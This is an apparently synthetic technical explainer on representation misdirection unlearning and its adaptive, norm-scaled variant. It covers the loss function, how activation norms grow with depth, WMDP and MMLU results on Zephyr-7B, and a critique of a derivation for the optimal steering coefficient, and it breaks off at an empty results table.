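# Adaptive steering coefficients and layer-wise variants of representation misdirection unlearning

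## How representation misdirection works and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the target is often hazardous knowledge, such as how to alter viruses in a laboratory or break into computers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) attempts this by fine-tuning the model, or training it briefly further, so that text about the hazardous subject produces disordered internal states while other text produces nearly the same states as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU together with a test of hazardous knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, and several variants keep its basic loss function but change one or two parts of it.

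### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

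In the RMU literature, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at the output of a given layer. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. A very large vector added early therefore reaches every later layer, which is why changing a few early layers can disable the rest of the network on chosen inputs.

### The loss

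RMU needs a forget set, text that represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, text that represents everything the model should keep. Li and colleagues built the biosecurity forget set from the PubMed papers behind their test questions and the cybersecurity forget set by crawling GitHub. They did not train on the test questions themselves. They had collected general biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, because it was less likely to reteach the removed material. They therefore used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

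Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation of token $t$ in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ for the activation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. Both come from one chosen layer $\ell$, the unlearn layer. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\Big]$$

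and training minimises $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$.

The unit vector $u$ gives the direction of the target. Li and colleagues draw each of its coordinates at random between 0 and 1, rescale the result to unit length, and use the same vector for the whole run. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method that adds a random vector to the activation. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed vector, but the unlearning failed when the vector was redrawn at each step, because successive updates pulled in conflicting directions. Since the coordinates of $u$ are all positive, independent draws tend to point in similar directions, with an expected cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with near zero for vectors with random signs.

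The steering coefficient $c$ is the length of the target. Its role is easier to see after a little algebra. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the activation $h$ and $u$, then

$$\|h - c\,u\|^2 = (\|h\| - c)^2 + 2c\,\|h\|\,(1 - \cos\varphi).$$

The first part penalises activations of the wrong length, and the second penalises activations that point in the wrong direction. CUT, an earlier version of Li and colleagues' method, steered activations toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. After further experiments, they attributed its success mainly to the growth in activation norm, so they replaced the direction with a random one of equal length, and performance did not drop.

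The retain weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model's activations on ordinary text. In the retain loss, each token's target is its own activation from before unlearning, so this loss preserves differences between tokens that the forget loss would erase.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) defines the activation in its loss slightly differently, as the average over all tokens of a text. Taken literally, this is a weaker requirement than the token-by-token version above, since individual tokens could vary widely as long as their mean equaled $c\,u$.

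### One training step

Dang and colleagues train with batches of four texts. A step runs as follows.

1. Four forget texts, cut to at most 512 tokens for biology or 768 for cybersecurity, pass through the model as far as layer $\ell$. Each token contributes its squared distance from $c\,u$.
2. Retain texts pass through both the model and the frozen copy. Each token contributes the squared distance between its two activations, and $\alpha$ multiplies the average.
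3. Backpropagation computes how the sum would change with each trainable weight, and the optimiser (AdamW, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$) adjusts the weights of layers $\ell$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell-2$. All other weights stay as they were.

A run takes 500 such steps. To remove two subjects at once, Li and colleagues alternate between one update on biology and one on cybersecurity.

At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are zero and the forget loss alone determines the update. After that, the retain loss heavily penalizes any change to activations on ordinary text. With $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, a forget token whose activation is negligibly short contributes $6.5^2 \approx 42$ to the loss, and a retain token contributes as much if its activation moves only about 0.19 from its original position. On Yi-34B, a larger open model,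 Li and colleagues found that activation norms on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 steps, while those on benign biology and computing text stayed near their original values.

When the forget loss gets close to zero, every token of a hazardous text sits at nearly the same point. *Forget What Comes Next* explains that later layers then receive the same vector whichever fact the text concerned, so they can no longer give different answers to different questions. Dang and colleagues make the argument in terms of logits. If each forget token lands at $c\,u$ plus a small Gaussian error, the logits are approximately normally distributed around whatever the later layers compute from $c\,u$, which does not depend on the prompt. They found that the top logits of tokens generated by the RMU model were lower than the original model's, a sign of lower confidence that fits this argument at least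 loosely. The resulting output is gibberish. In an example from the informal research note *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an RMU model answers a virology question with the word "The" and a long run of blank lines.

Squared distance also gives activations with large norms far more influence than those with small norms, which can make unlearning fail. In GPT-2, a small older model, the first token of a text has an activation norm of about 3,000, compared with about 87 for other tokens. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that nearly all of the update went into changing the activation at that position. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten stayed at 100%, and the model got worse at predicting text in general. Leaving the first position out of the loss fixed this problem, but GPT-2 still did not forget enough.

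### Three meanings of "the layer"

Papers on RMU often give a single layer number, and it can stand for different things.

A layer number usually refers to the unlearn layer, where the loss compares activations with the target, but the numbering can differ by one. "Layer 7" in the original code means the output of layer 7, which is also the input to layer 8, so *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* finds the jump in activation norm at layer 8 of the same model.

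The trained layers are the ones whose weights change. The forget loss can alter an activation only by changing weights at or below the point where the activation appears. Li and colleagues found it enough to train the MLPs in the unlearn layer and the two layers before it, on the view that MLPs encode the model's knowledge. According to the same research note, the released implementation changes only the MLPs' output weights. These choices are tied to the unlearn layer only for convenience, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the unlearn layer, the trained layers and the subset of weights independently.

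RMU does not locate the knowledge it is meant to remove. A fact may depend on weights in many layers, and training does not change those above the unlearn layer. Li and colleagues concede that a method that alters three layers may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it. *Compared to What?* tried to apply the loss where the knowledge is. On GPT-2, where the facts to be forgotten concerned cities, it moved the loss from block 6 to block 9, where a simple linear classifier can identify the city from the activation, and applied the loss only at the last prompt token and the answer. Forgetting still fell short of the intended range. The same setup at block 21 of 28 succeeded on Qwen3, a newer model, after 1,000 steps. However, being able to read a fact at some layer is weak evidence that the layer stores it, since the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote.

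### The usual setting

Most comparisons use Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. The standard recipe sets the unlearn layer to 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, and trains layers 5, 6 and 7. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still pairs Zephyr-7B with the same hazardous corpora and Wikitext. This shared setup makes results easy to compare, but it also means much of the evidence concerns a model far weaker than current ones.

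Li and colleagues chose the values by search, separately for each of three models. Accuracies below are percentages before and after RMU.

| Model | Unlearn layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

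Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B use the same unlearn layer, but the steering coefficient $c$ is 46 times larger for Mixtral. The right value also changes with depth inside a single model, so a value of $c$ means little unless the model and layer are also given.

### Reading the scores

The three right-hand columns come from multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Unlearning studies generally report the first two, and Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The questions are proxies that cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and the team removed anything its experts judged sensitive. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private as a check, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them was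 close to its public score both before and after RMU.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures what knowledge the model has kept after unlearning. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the test and reported that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. It estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

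Every question on both tests has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. The scoring program compares the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer, so even a model that writes only gibberish gets a score. On 1,273 questions, pure guessing has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Any score from roughly 22.6% to 27.4% is therefore consistent with guessing, and 23% doesn't show more thorough forgetting than 26%. Scores also vary between runs. Dang and colleagues used the standard $c$, $\alpha$ and unlearn layer on Zephyr-7B and got 28.8% on WMDP-Bio, while Li and colleagues got 31.2%.

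A low WMDP score alone is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a model that has lost its general abilities also scores low. In one test of their own variant, Dang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with biology and computing texts as the retain set. With layer 6 as the unlearn layer, WMDP accuracy fell to 28.1% for biology and 24.6% for cybersecurity, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 58.1% to 30.1%, which means the model had lost most of its general knowledge.

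An MMLU average can hide damage to the subjects closest to the forget set, since they are a small part of the total. After RMU, Mixtral's overall score dropped by 1.1 points, but its virology score dropped from 50.0% to 34.3% and its computer security score from 80.0% to 58.0%. Its college biology score barely changed. Some of the loss may be unavoidable where harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap, though Li and colleagues treat it as a lack of precision.

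Multiple-choice questions also do not test whether a model could help someone through a long project. A score near chance shows only that the model fails to pick the right letter under ordinary prompting. Finding out whether someone can recover the knowledge requires separate tests.

### What the variants change

The first thing a variant can change is the target's length. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed $c$ with the norm of the original activation times a scaling factor $\beta$, so the target becomes $\beta\,\|h_0(t)\|\,u$.

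Other variants change the steering direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a version with the target $h_0(t) + c\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a random unit vector. This shifts each activation from its original position instead of pulling them all toward one point. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a vector whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, together with a map of how important each coordinate is for the given text.

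The choice of layers covers both the unlearn layer and the trained layers, and a variant can move either one without the other.

A variant can also change the distance measure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) projects the activation onto its minor components, the directions in which activations vary least, before comparing it with $c\,u$. *Forget What Comes Next* drops the target point and penalises statistical dependence between the activation and the next token. It proves that a small RMU loss implies that this dependence is small, but the dependence can be zero while activations are still spread out and the RMU loss is still large.

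Finally, a variant may add losses to $L$, usually to make relearning harder. Each added loss has its own weight to tune along with $\alpha$.

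## Why a fixed steering coefficient fails at deeper layers

RMU gives every forget token a target of the same length, $c$, regardless of the layer where the loss is applied. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the method fail when the unlearn layer is deep. Activation norms grow with depth, and on Zephyr-7B they found that the norm on forget texts starts below 6.5 at layers 3 to 10 and above it at layers 11 to 31. When the norm starts below $c$, training raises it toward $c$ and the forget loss converges, but when it starts above $c$, it hardly changes and the loss does not converge. The activations on hazardous text then stay roughly the same, and the model still answers as it did before.

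Researchers outside the unlearning literature have documented the norm growth, and the accuracy figures clearly show the failure at deep layers. It is less certain that the norm growth causes the failure, because a squared-distance loss does not prevent a long vector from shrinking.

### Why norms grow

Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each layer, rescaling the vector to a standard length. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that both attention and the MLP receive only this normalised vector. A layer's output therefore depends on the stream's direction but not its length. That output is then added to the stream without rescaling.

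The sum grows faster when the layers' contributions point in similar directions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared norm is then $L$, so the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. If the contributions all pointed the same way, the norm would be $L$. *LayerRoPE* (2026) cites a proof of growth on the order of $L$ for the standard design.

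The stream's norm can grow even faster. A layer has to add a vector about as long as the stream itself to overwrite what the stream holds, so later layers need larger vectors to do this as the stream grows. Suppose each layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and 30% as long. The norm then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.09} \approx 1.044$ per layer and more than doubles in 20 layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports exponential growth in several models and similar growth in the matrices that write into the stream.

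These estimates agree that the norm grows with depth but differ on the rate. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), simply adding layer outputs to the residual stream biases its norm upward unless those outputs systematically oppose the stream's current direction. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design built to avoid this growth.

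The growth need not be smooth, however. In Llama 3.1 70B, the angle between each layer's contribution and the stream changes abruptly around the middle of the network. Some newer architectures keep the norm bounded by replacing plain addition with a learned combination of earlier layers. In such a model, a value of $c$ that worked at one layer might well work at many others, and the premise of Dang and colleagues' argument would not hold.

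### Adding a short vector to a long one

An example shows why the ratio of $c$ to the norm matters. Suppose a forget token's activation is at right angles to $u$, and the trained layers add $6.5\,u$ to it. The norms in the table are invented.

| Original norm | Norm after adding $6.5\,u$ | Cosine with $u$ | Cosine with original activation | Forget loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 51 → 9 |
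| 6.5 | 9.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 85 → 42 |
| 30 | 30.7 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 942 → 900 |

The next layer normalises its input, so it responds mostly to the input's direction. A token that started at norm 3 now points mostly along $u$, but one that started at norm 30 still points in almost the same direction as before, and the later layers can process it more or less as usual. To reach a cosine of 0.91 with $u$ at norm 30, the trained layers would have to add $65\,u$.

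The steering coefficient limits how much of the random direction $u$ training will add. If the original activation has norm $n$ and stays in place, adding $k\,u$ with a coefficient of 6.5 gives a loss of $n^2 + (k - 6.5)^2$, which is lowest at $k = 6.5$ for every $n$. When $n$ is large, the $n^2$ term dominates the loss, and adding $u$ cannot reduce that term.

Reducing that term means cancelling the original activation. With the unlearn layer at 20, for example, training changes only layers 18, 19 and 20, and the stream entering them already holds the sum of the embedding and the outputs of layers 0 to 17. To reach $c\,u$, the three trained layers must add the negative of that sum as well as $6.5\,u$. Because the sum differs from token to token, the correction must too.

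Normalisation makes it harder for a layer to cancel what is already in the residual stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a layer's normalised input doesn't include the stream's length at a particular token, so the layer can match that length only on average. It could learn which direction to cancel and still subtract too much or too little. The survey mentions a hypothesis that some components of ordinary models do erase material from the stream, so cancellation is probably possible, but it is much harder to learn in 500 steps than adding one fixed vector.

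Where RMU works, it also seems to do something close to adding a fixed vector. The research note *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes an RMU version of Zephyr-7B as injecting a large random vector on hazardous prompts. It proposes that this happens because neurons that already fire on such prompts get new output weights pointing along the random direction, but preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive.

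On this account, the loss does not converge because of a limit on what three layers can learn to write, and an activation norm above $c$ is more a sign of this limit than a separate cause. The loss $\|h - c\,u\|^2$ has its minimum at $c\,u$ wherever $h$ starts. Its gradient, $2(h - c\,u)$, is larger for a long activation than for a short one, but the steps are not proportionally larger because AdamW rescales gradients before it updates the weights.

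The flat norm curves at deep layers are also weaker evidence than they look. In the example, adding the full $6.5\,u$ at norm 30 raises the norm by only 2%. A flat curve is therefore equally consistent with a model that has learned nothing and one that has added all the $u$ the loss rewards. The cosine with $u$ at deep layers would distinguish the two, but Dang and colleagues plot the cosine only for layer 7.

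### Start tokens and averaged norms

A single norm per layer hides large differences between tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual criterion, a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, and reports that the values stay roughly constant through most middle layers.

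Zephyr-7B probably inherits this behaviour from its base model, Mistral-7B. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that a start-of-text marker triggers massive activations in Mistral-7B. It traces such activations to an MLP in an early layer, after which the residual connections carry them forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP as the main source, and reports that the affected token's activations become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

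At layer 7, where RMU is applied, the start token probably has a norm above 100, at least 15 times the standard $c$. RMU can hardly change this token's activation. An activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so if every text begins with the same start token, its activation is the same in hazardous and ordinary text. The forget loss pushes that activation toward $c\,u$, while the retain loss, with a weight of 1,200, penalizes any change. The combined loss is lowest when the activation moves about 1/1,200 of the way to $c\,u$.

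Under the token-by-token version of the loss, a start token of norm 100 would add at least $(100 - 6.5)^2 / 512 \approx 17$ to the average loss on a 512-token text, however long training ran. The loss on tokens with negligible activations starts at about 42. The forget loss can therefore stay well above zero while the model forgets, so a loss that fails to converge does not by itself show that unlearning failed.

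The model also depends on its massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reviews experiments in which setting these activations to zero severely damaged performance, while replacing them with their average value did little harm. Sun and colleagues describe them as acting like constant bias terms. An RMU run that did shrink them toward 6.5 would likely break the model on all text.

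Averaging also affects the layer at which the norm crosses $c$. Dang and colleagues' loss uses a text's mean activation, and the mean of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical vector among them. If they plotted the norm of that mean, the activation norms of individual tokens may pass 6.5 some layers before layer 11. The effect could be modest, because activations of unrelated tokens tend to share a direction, which the survey calls anisotropy.

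### The layer sweep

The clearest evidence that RMU fails at deeper layers is a sweep that keeps $c = 6.5$ and moves the unlearn layer from 3 to 31. An earlier draft by Dang, Pham and colleagues, *On the Effect of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, gives the accuracies for every layer of Zephyr-7B.

| Unlearn layer | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
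| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 31.0 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 57.0 |
| 7 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 30.4 | 56.8 |
| 9 | 41.1 | 29.1 | 57.2 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 57.9 |
| 11 | 62.7 | 37.2 | 57.7 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 57.3 |
| 14 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 57.9 |
| 16 | 64.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| 20 | 63.2 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
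| 31 | 64.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

From layer 16 on, RMU has essentially no effect on any of the three tests. MMLU accuracy stays within a point of the original, which suggests the model has barely changed.

The change between layers 10 and 11 is less sharp than the paper's division into early and later layers suggests. Biology accuracy starts climbing at layer 8 and reaches 50.9% at layer 10, where the norm is supposedly still below $c$. Cybersecurity accuracy stays near 30% through layer 10 and then takes about five more layers to return to its original level. The worked example would predict this gradual change, since the cosine with $u$ passes smoothly through 0.71 when the norm equals $c$.

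A norm below $c$ isn't enough for forgetting either. The norms are smallest at layers 3 and 4, yet cybersecurity accuracy is 43.0% and 42.1% there, almost where it began. Biology accuracy at layer 3 fell by half in the same run. Large activation norms therefore don't explain why the model retains its cybersecurity knowledge at these layers.

The sweep also confounds norm with depth. Moving the unlearn layer deeper raises the norm relative to $c$, but it also leaves fewer layers above to disrupt and more computation already completed below. The earlier draft's conjecture was about depth: models are more confident of their predictions in later layers and so harder to unlearn there. Separating the two explanations requires raising the target's length at a deep layer. Adaptive RMU does this, and *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which uses Adaptive RMU to remove facts, even favours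 middle-to-later layers.

Settings on other models at least confirm that 6.5 is not a generally applicable value. Li and colleagues needed a much larger $c$ for Yi-34B and Mixtral, and the model card for *gemma 2 2b it rmu golf*, an unlearned version of a small Google model, lists a steering coefficient of 1,000 at layer 8, with $\alpha = 50$. That model's accuracy on held-out questions from the material it was meant to forget fell from 80% to 32%.

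### What a larger coefficient costs

A coefficient of 6.5 may be too small for deep layers, and Dang and colleagues tried larger ones on Zephyr-7B. The thesis *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, 2025) lists the values tested as 6.5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100. Larger coefficients made WMDP accuracy fall faster during training and tended to make it fall further, but they also caused a significant drop in MMLU accuracy. Dang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that $c$ has a sweet spot.

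Part of the drop in general knowledge may come from keeping the retain weight $\alpha$ at 1,200 while raising $c$ from 6.5 to 100. A forget token with a negligible activation contributes $c^2$ to the loss, so this increase multiplies its contribution by about 237. The retain loss then counts for much less in comparison, which allows training to make larger changes to how the model processes ordinary text. A sweep that retuned $\alpha$ for each $c$ might therefore show a smaller drop. The experiment shows only that raising $c$ alone substantially reduces general knowledge.

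In separate runs at layer 7 with coefficients of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the cosine between $u$ and the activations on the forget texts rose with $c$, and at 5 and 10 most of the cosines were close to 1. This is good evidence that a larger coefficient brings activations closer to the random direction. Adding $cu$ to an activation of norm 3 at right angles to $u$ would give cosines of 0.32, 0.55, 0.86 and 0.96. If the measured values at $c = 5$ really are above 0.86, then either the norms at layer 7 are below 3 or training also removes some of the original activation. Some removal would be unsurprising at an early layer, where the original activations are small.

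In the same runs, the model's top logits fell as $c$ grew. Dang and colleagues' explanation is that a larger $c$ makes the output more random, because the target's variance is $c^2$ times that of $u$. But training draws $u$ once and keeps it fixed, so this variance describes how targets would differ between separate runs and has little bearing on how one model's answers vary between prompts. The RMU models' top logits were in fact less spread out than the original model's. A simpler explanation is that a long vector stays in the residual stream and makes everything later layers add to it small by comparison.

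### The derivation of an optimal coefficient

Dang and colleagues also try to derive the best $c$ mathematically. Let $\hat h$ be the average activation on the forget set at the unlearn layer, and let $g$ stand for the layers that follow. They define the noise sensitivity of $g$ as the relative change in its output when a vector $\xi$ disturbs its input:

$$\Phi = \frac{\|g(\hat h + \xi) - g(\hat h)\|^2}{\|g(\hat h)\|^2}$$

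RMU replaces $\hat h$ with $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error, so they set $\xi = c\,u + \epsilon - \hat h$. They then treat unlearning as the problem of making $\Phi$ as small as possible. Since $g$ is too complicated to handle directly, they replace it with its linear approximation, the Jacobian matrix $J$. The numerator becomes $\|J(c\,u + \epsilon - \hat h)\|^2$, which is quadratic in $c$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

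$$c^* = \frac{\|J(\hat h - \epsilon)\|}{\|Ju\|}\,\cos\big(Ju,\; J(\hat h - \epsilon)\big).$$

The algebra is correct, but minimising $\Phi$ is a strange goal for unlearning. If $\hat h$ is the original activation, $\Phi$ measures how far the later layers' output moves when $c\,u$ replaces it. The $c$ that minimises $\Phi$ therefore keeps the output on hazardous text as close as possible to the original, which is the opposite of what RMU is meant to do. The RMU loss also does not contain $\Phi$, since it compares activations with $c\,u$ at the unlearn layer and does not involve the output of $g$.

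Taking $\hat h$ from the model after unlearning does not fix the derivation. Dang's restatement in the thesis assumes that activations in the unlearned model equal $c\,u + \epsilon$. Under that assumption, $\xi$ and $\Phi$ are both zero for every value of $c$, so there is nothing to optimise.

If $J$ leaves vectors unchanged and $\epsilon$ is zero, the formula reduces to $c^* = \|\hat h\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\hat h$ and $u$. The activations in the worked example are at right angles to $u$, so the best coefficient would be 0 at both norm 3 and norm 30. At any angle, it would be at most the norm of $\hat h$. Yet Dang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that unlearning works when $c$ is higher than the norm.

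They read the formula as showing that $c$ and the cosine rise together, and take the cosine measurements as confirmation. But the formula relates the cosine to the minimising value $c^*$ for a given activation, while the experiment measured how training with a larger $c$ changes activations. The geometry of adding a longer vector explains that result without the derivation.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not directly determine how large $c$ should be at each layer. They therefore added a fixed disturbance to the average forget activation and measured the sensitivity, $\Phi$, for layers 3 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Sensitivity fell with depth in all three models, so they infer that later layers need a larger $c$.

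That inference is reasonable, but growth in the activation norm may already explain why deeper layers look less sensitive. A disturbance of length 1 is a third of an activation of norm 3 and a thirtieth of one of norm 30, so deeper layers would look less sensitive even if they processed inputs the same way. The same reasoning applies to a result they count as verification, in which an RMU model's sensitivity was lowest at layer 8, just above the unlearn layer. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* found a bump in the norm at exactly that point, and a longer activation would make a fixed disturbance matter less. The sensitivity measurement indicates which way $c$ should change with depth, but not what its value should be. The norm at the chosen layer does provide a scale for $c$, and Adaptive RMU uses that norm to set the target's length.

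## Scaling the target by the activation norm

Adaptive RMU changes one thing in RMU, the length of the target. Dang and colleagues replace the fixed coefficient $c$ with a multiple of the length the activation had before unlearning, so a text with long activations gets a long target. For forget texts $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\big\|h_\theta(x) - \beta\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u\big\|^2\Big]$$

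where $\beta$ is the scaling factor. The random direction $u$, the retain loss and its weight $\alpha$ stay as they were.

### The algorithm

The norm comes from the frozen copy of the model, so each text's target stays fixed for the whole run. If the norm came from the model being trained, the activation would never settle, because with $\beta$ above 1 the target would move further away each time the activation grew toward it. A training step is the same as in RMU, except that the forget text also passes through the frozen model as far as layer $\ell$, and the target's length is $\beta$ times the norm of the resulting activation.

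With $\beta = 5$, an original activation of norm 3 gets a target of norm 15, and one of norm 30 gets a target of norm 150.

The scaling factor $\beta$ still needs tuning. Dang and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report all their results at 5. They acknowledge that choosing $\beta$ by hand leaves the problem of setting the coefficient partly unsolved. The retain weight, the unlearn layer, the trained layers and the learning rate must also be chosen. Because $\beta$ is a ratio, a value that works at one layer is more likely to work at another than a value of $c$, which is a length.

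The effect of $\beta$ depends on which activation's norm it multiplies. Dang and colleagues average activations over a text's tokens, so each text gets one norm and one target, and that norm is smaller than a typical token's. If all the tokens had the same norm and an average cosine similarity of 0.3 with one another, the norm of the average would be about 0.55 times each token's norm, and a $\beta$ of 5 would set the target at only 2.7 times a token's norm.

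Scaling each token's target by that token's own norm would cause a different problem. On a 512-token text, a start token with an activation of norm 100 would get a target of length 500 and initially add about 508 to the average loss. The ordinary tokens, with norm 3, would together add about 234. Most of the loss would then come from a single token whose activation the retain loss keeps close to its original value.

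Dang's thesis adds that the representation comes from the MLP module. If this is meant literally, $\|h_0\|$ would be the norm of what one MLP adds to the residual stream, which is usually smaller than the norm of the stream itself. The trained layers could then reach the target without cancelling anything that earlier layers added. But the remark may only concern which weights the method trains, and the formulas in both the thesis and the paper refer to the output of layer $\ell$.

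### RMU as Adaptive RMU with a shrinking β

The two methods are easier to compare after a change of units. Suppose that activations at the unlearn layer all have about the same norm $n$, on forget and retain texts alike. Let $\Delta$ be the change in a retain activation since the start of training. Dividing the Adaptive RMU loss by $n^2$ gives

$$\frac{L}{n^2} = \Big\|\frac{h_\theta}{n} - \beta u\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\Big\|\frac{\Delta}{n}\Big\|^2.$$

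Dividing a loss by a constant does not change where its minimum is, and it hardly changes the training steps, because AdamW rescales gradients. So when lengths are measured in units of $n$, Adaptive RMU's optimization problem is the same at every layer.

RMU's loss has the same form with $c/n$ in place of $\beta$. With $c = 6.5$, RMU behaves like Adaptive RMU with a $\beta$ of 2.2 at norm 3, 1 at norm 6.5 and 0.22 at norm 30. Adaptive RMU with $\beta = 5$ matches RMU at norm 1.3 and has a shorter target below that norm.

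Scaling the target by the activation norm changes how closely the activations passed to later layers align with $u$. If the trained layers add the whole target to an activation at right angles to $u$, its cosine with $u$ becomes $\beta/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$, which is 0.89 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.98 for $\beta = 5$, whatever the norm. A fixed $c$ of 6.5 gives only 0.21 at norm 30. Scaling thus keeps the target from being too short at deep layers, but the trained layers still have to learn to produce a much longer vector.

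### Results on Zephyr-7B

At layer 7, where RMU already works, Adaptive RMU lowers accuracy on hazardous questions more than RMU does, but it also removes more of the model's general knowledge. Dang and colleagues compare both with three older unlearning methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, whose scores they take from Li and colleagues.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
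| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |
| RMU, layer 7 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |

Adaptive RMU's two WMDP scores are consistent with guessing, while RMU's are slightly above it. Adaptive RMU's MMLU accuracy is 1.8 points lower than RMU's, a larger difference than sampling error would produce on a test of that size. Dang and colleagues' earlier draft combines forgetting and retention in one figure, the average of the drop in WMDP accuracy and the remaining MMLU accuracy. On this measure, Adaptive RMU beats RMU by 0.9 points and LLMU by 17.3.

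A higher $c$ would probably give much the same result at this layer. The adaptive target is longer than 6.5 whenever the norm exceeds 1.3, and longer targets had already lowered both WMDP and MMLU accuracy in the sweep of $c$ on Zephyr-7B.

Dang's thesis also includes two sample questions, one on identifying a microorganism and one on a JavaScript engine. The RMU model answers both correctly, while the Adaptive RMU model produces incoherent text. A model that guesses would get both right one time in sixteen, so these two examples are weak evidence of how the methods usually differ.

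The gains are larger at other layers. The table gives accuracy after RMU with $c = 6.5$ and after Adaptive RMU with $\beta = 5$.

| Unlearn layer | WMDP-Bio, RMU / Adaptive | WMDP-Cyber, RMU / Adaptive | MMLU, RMU / Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
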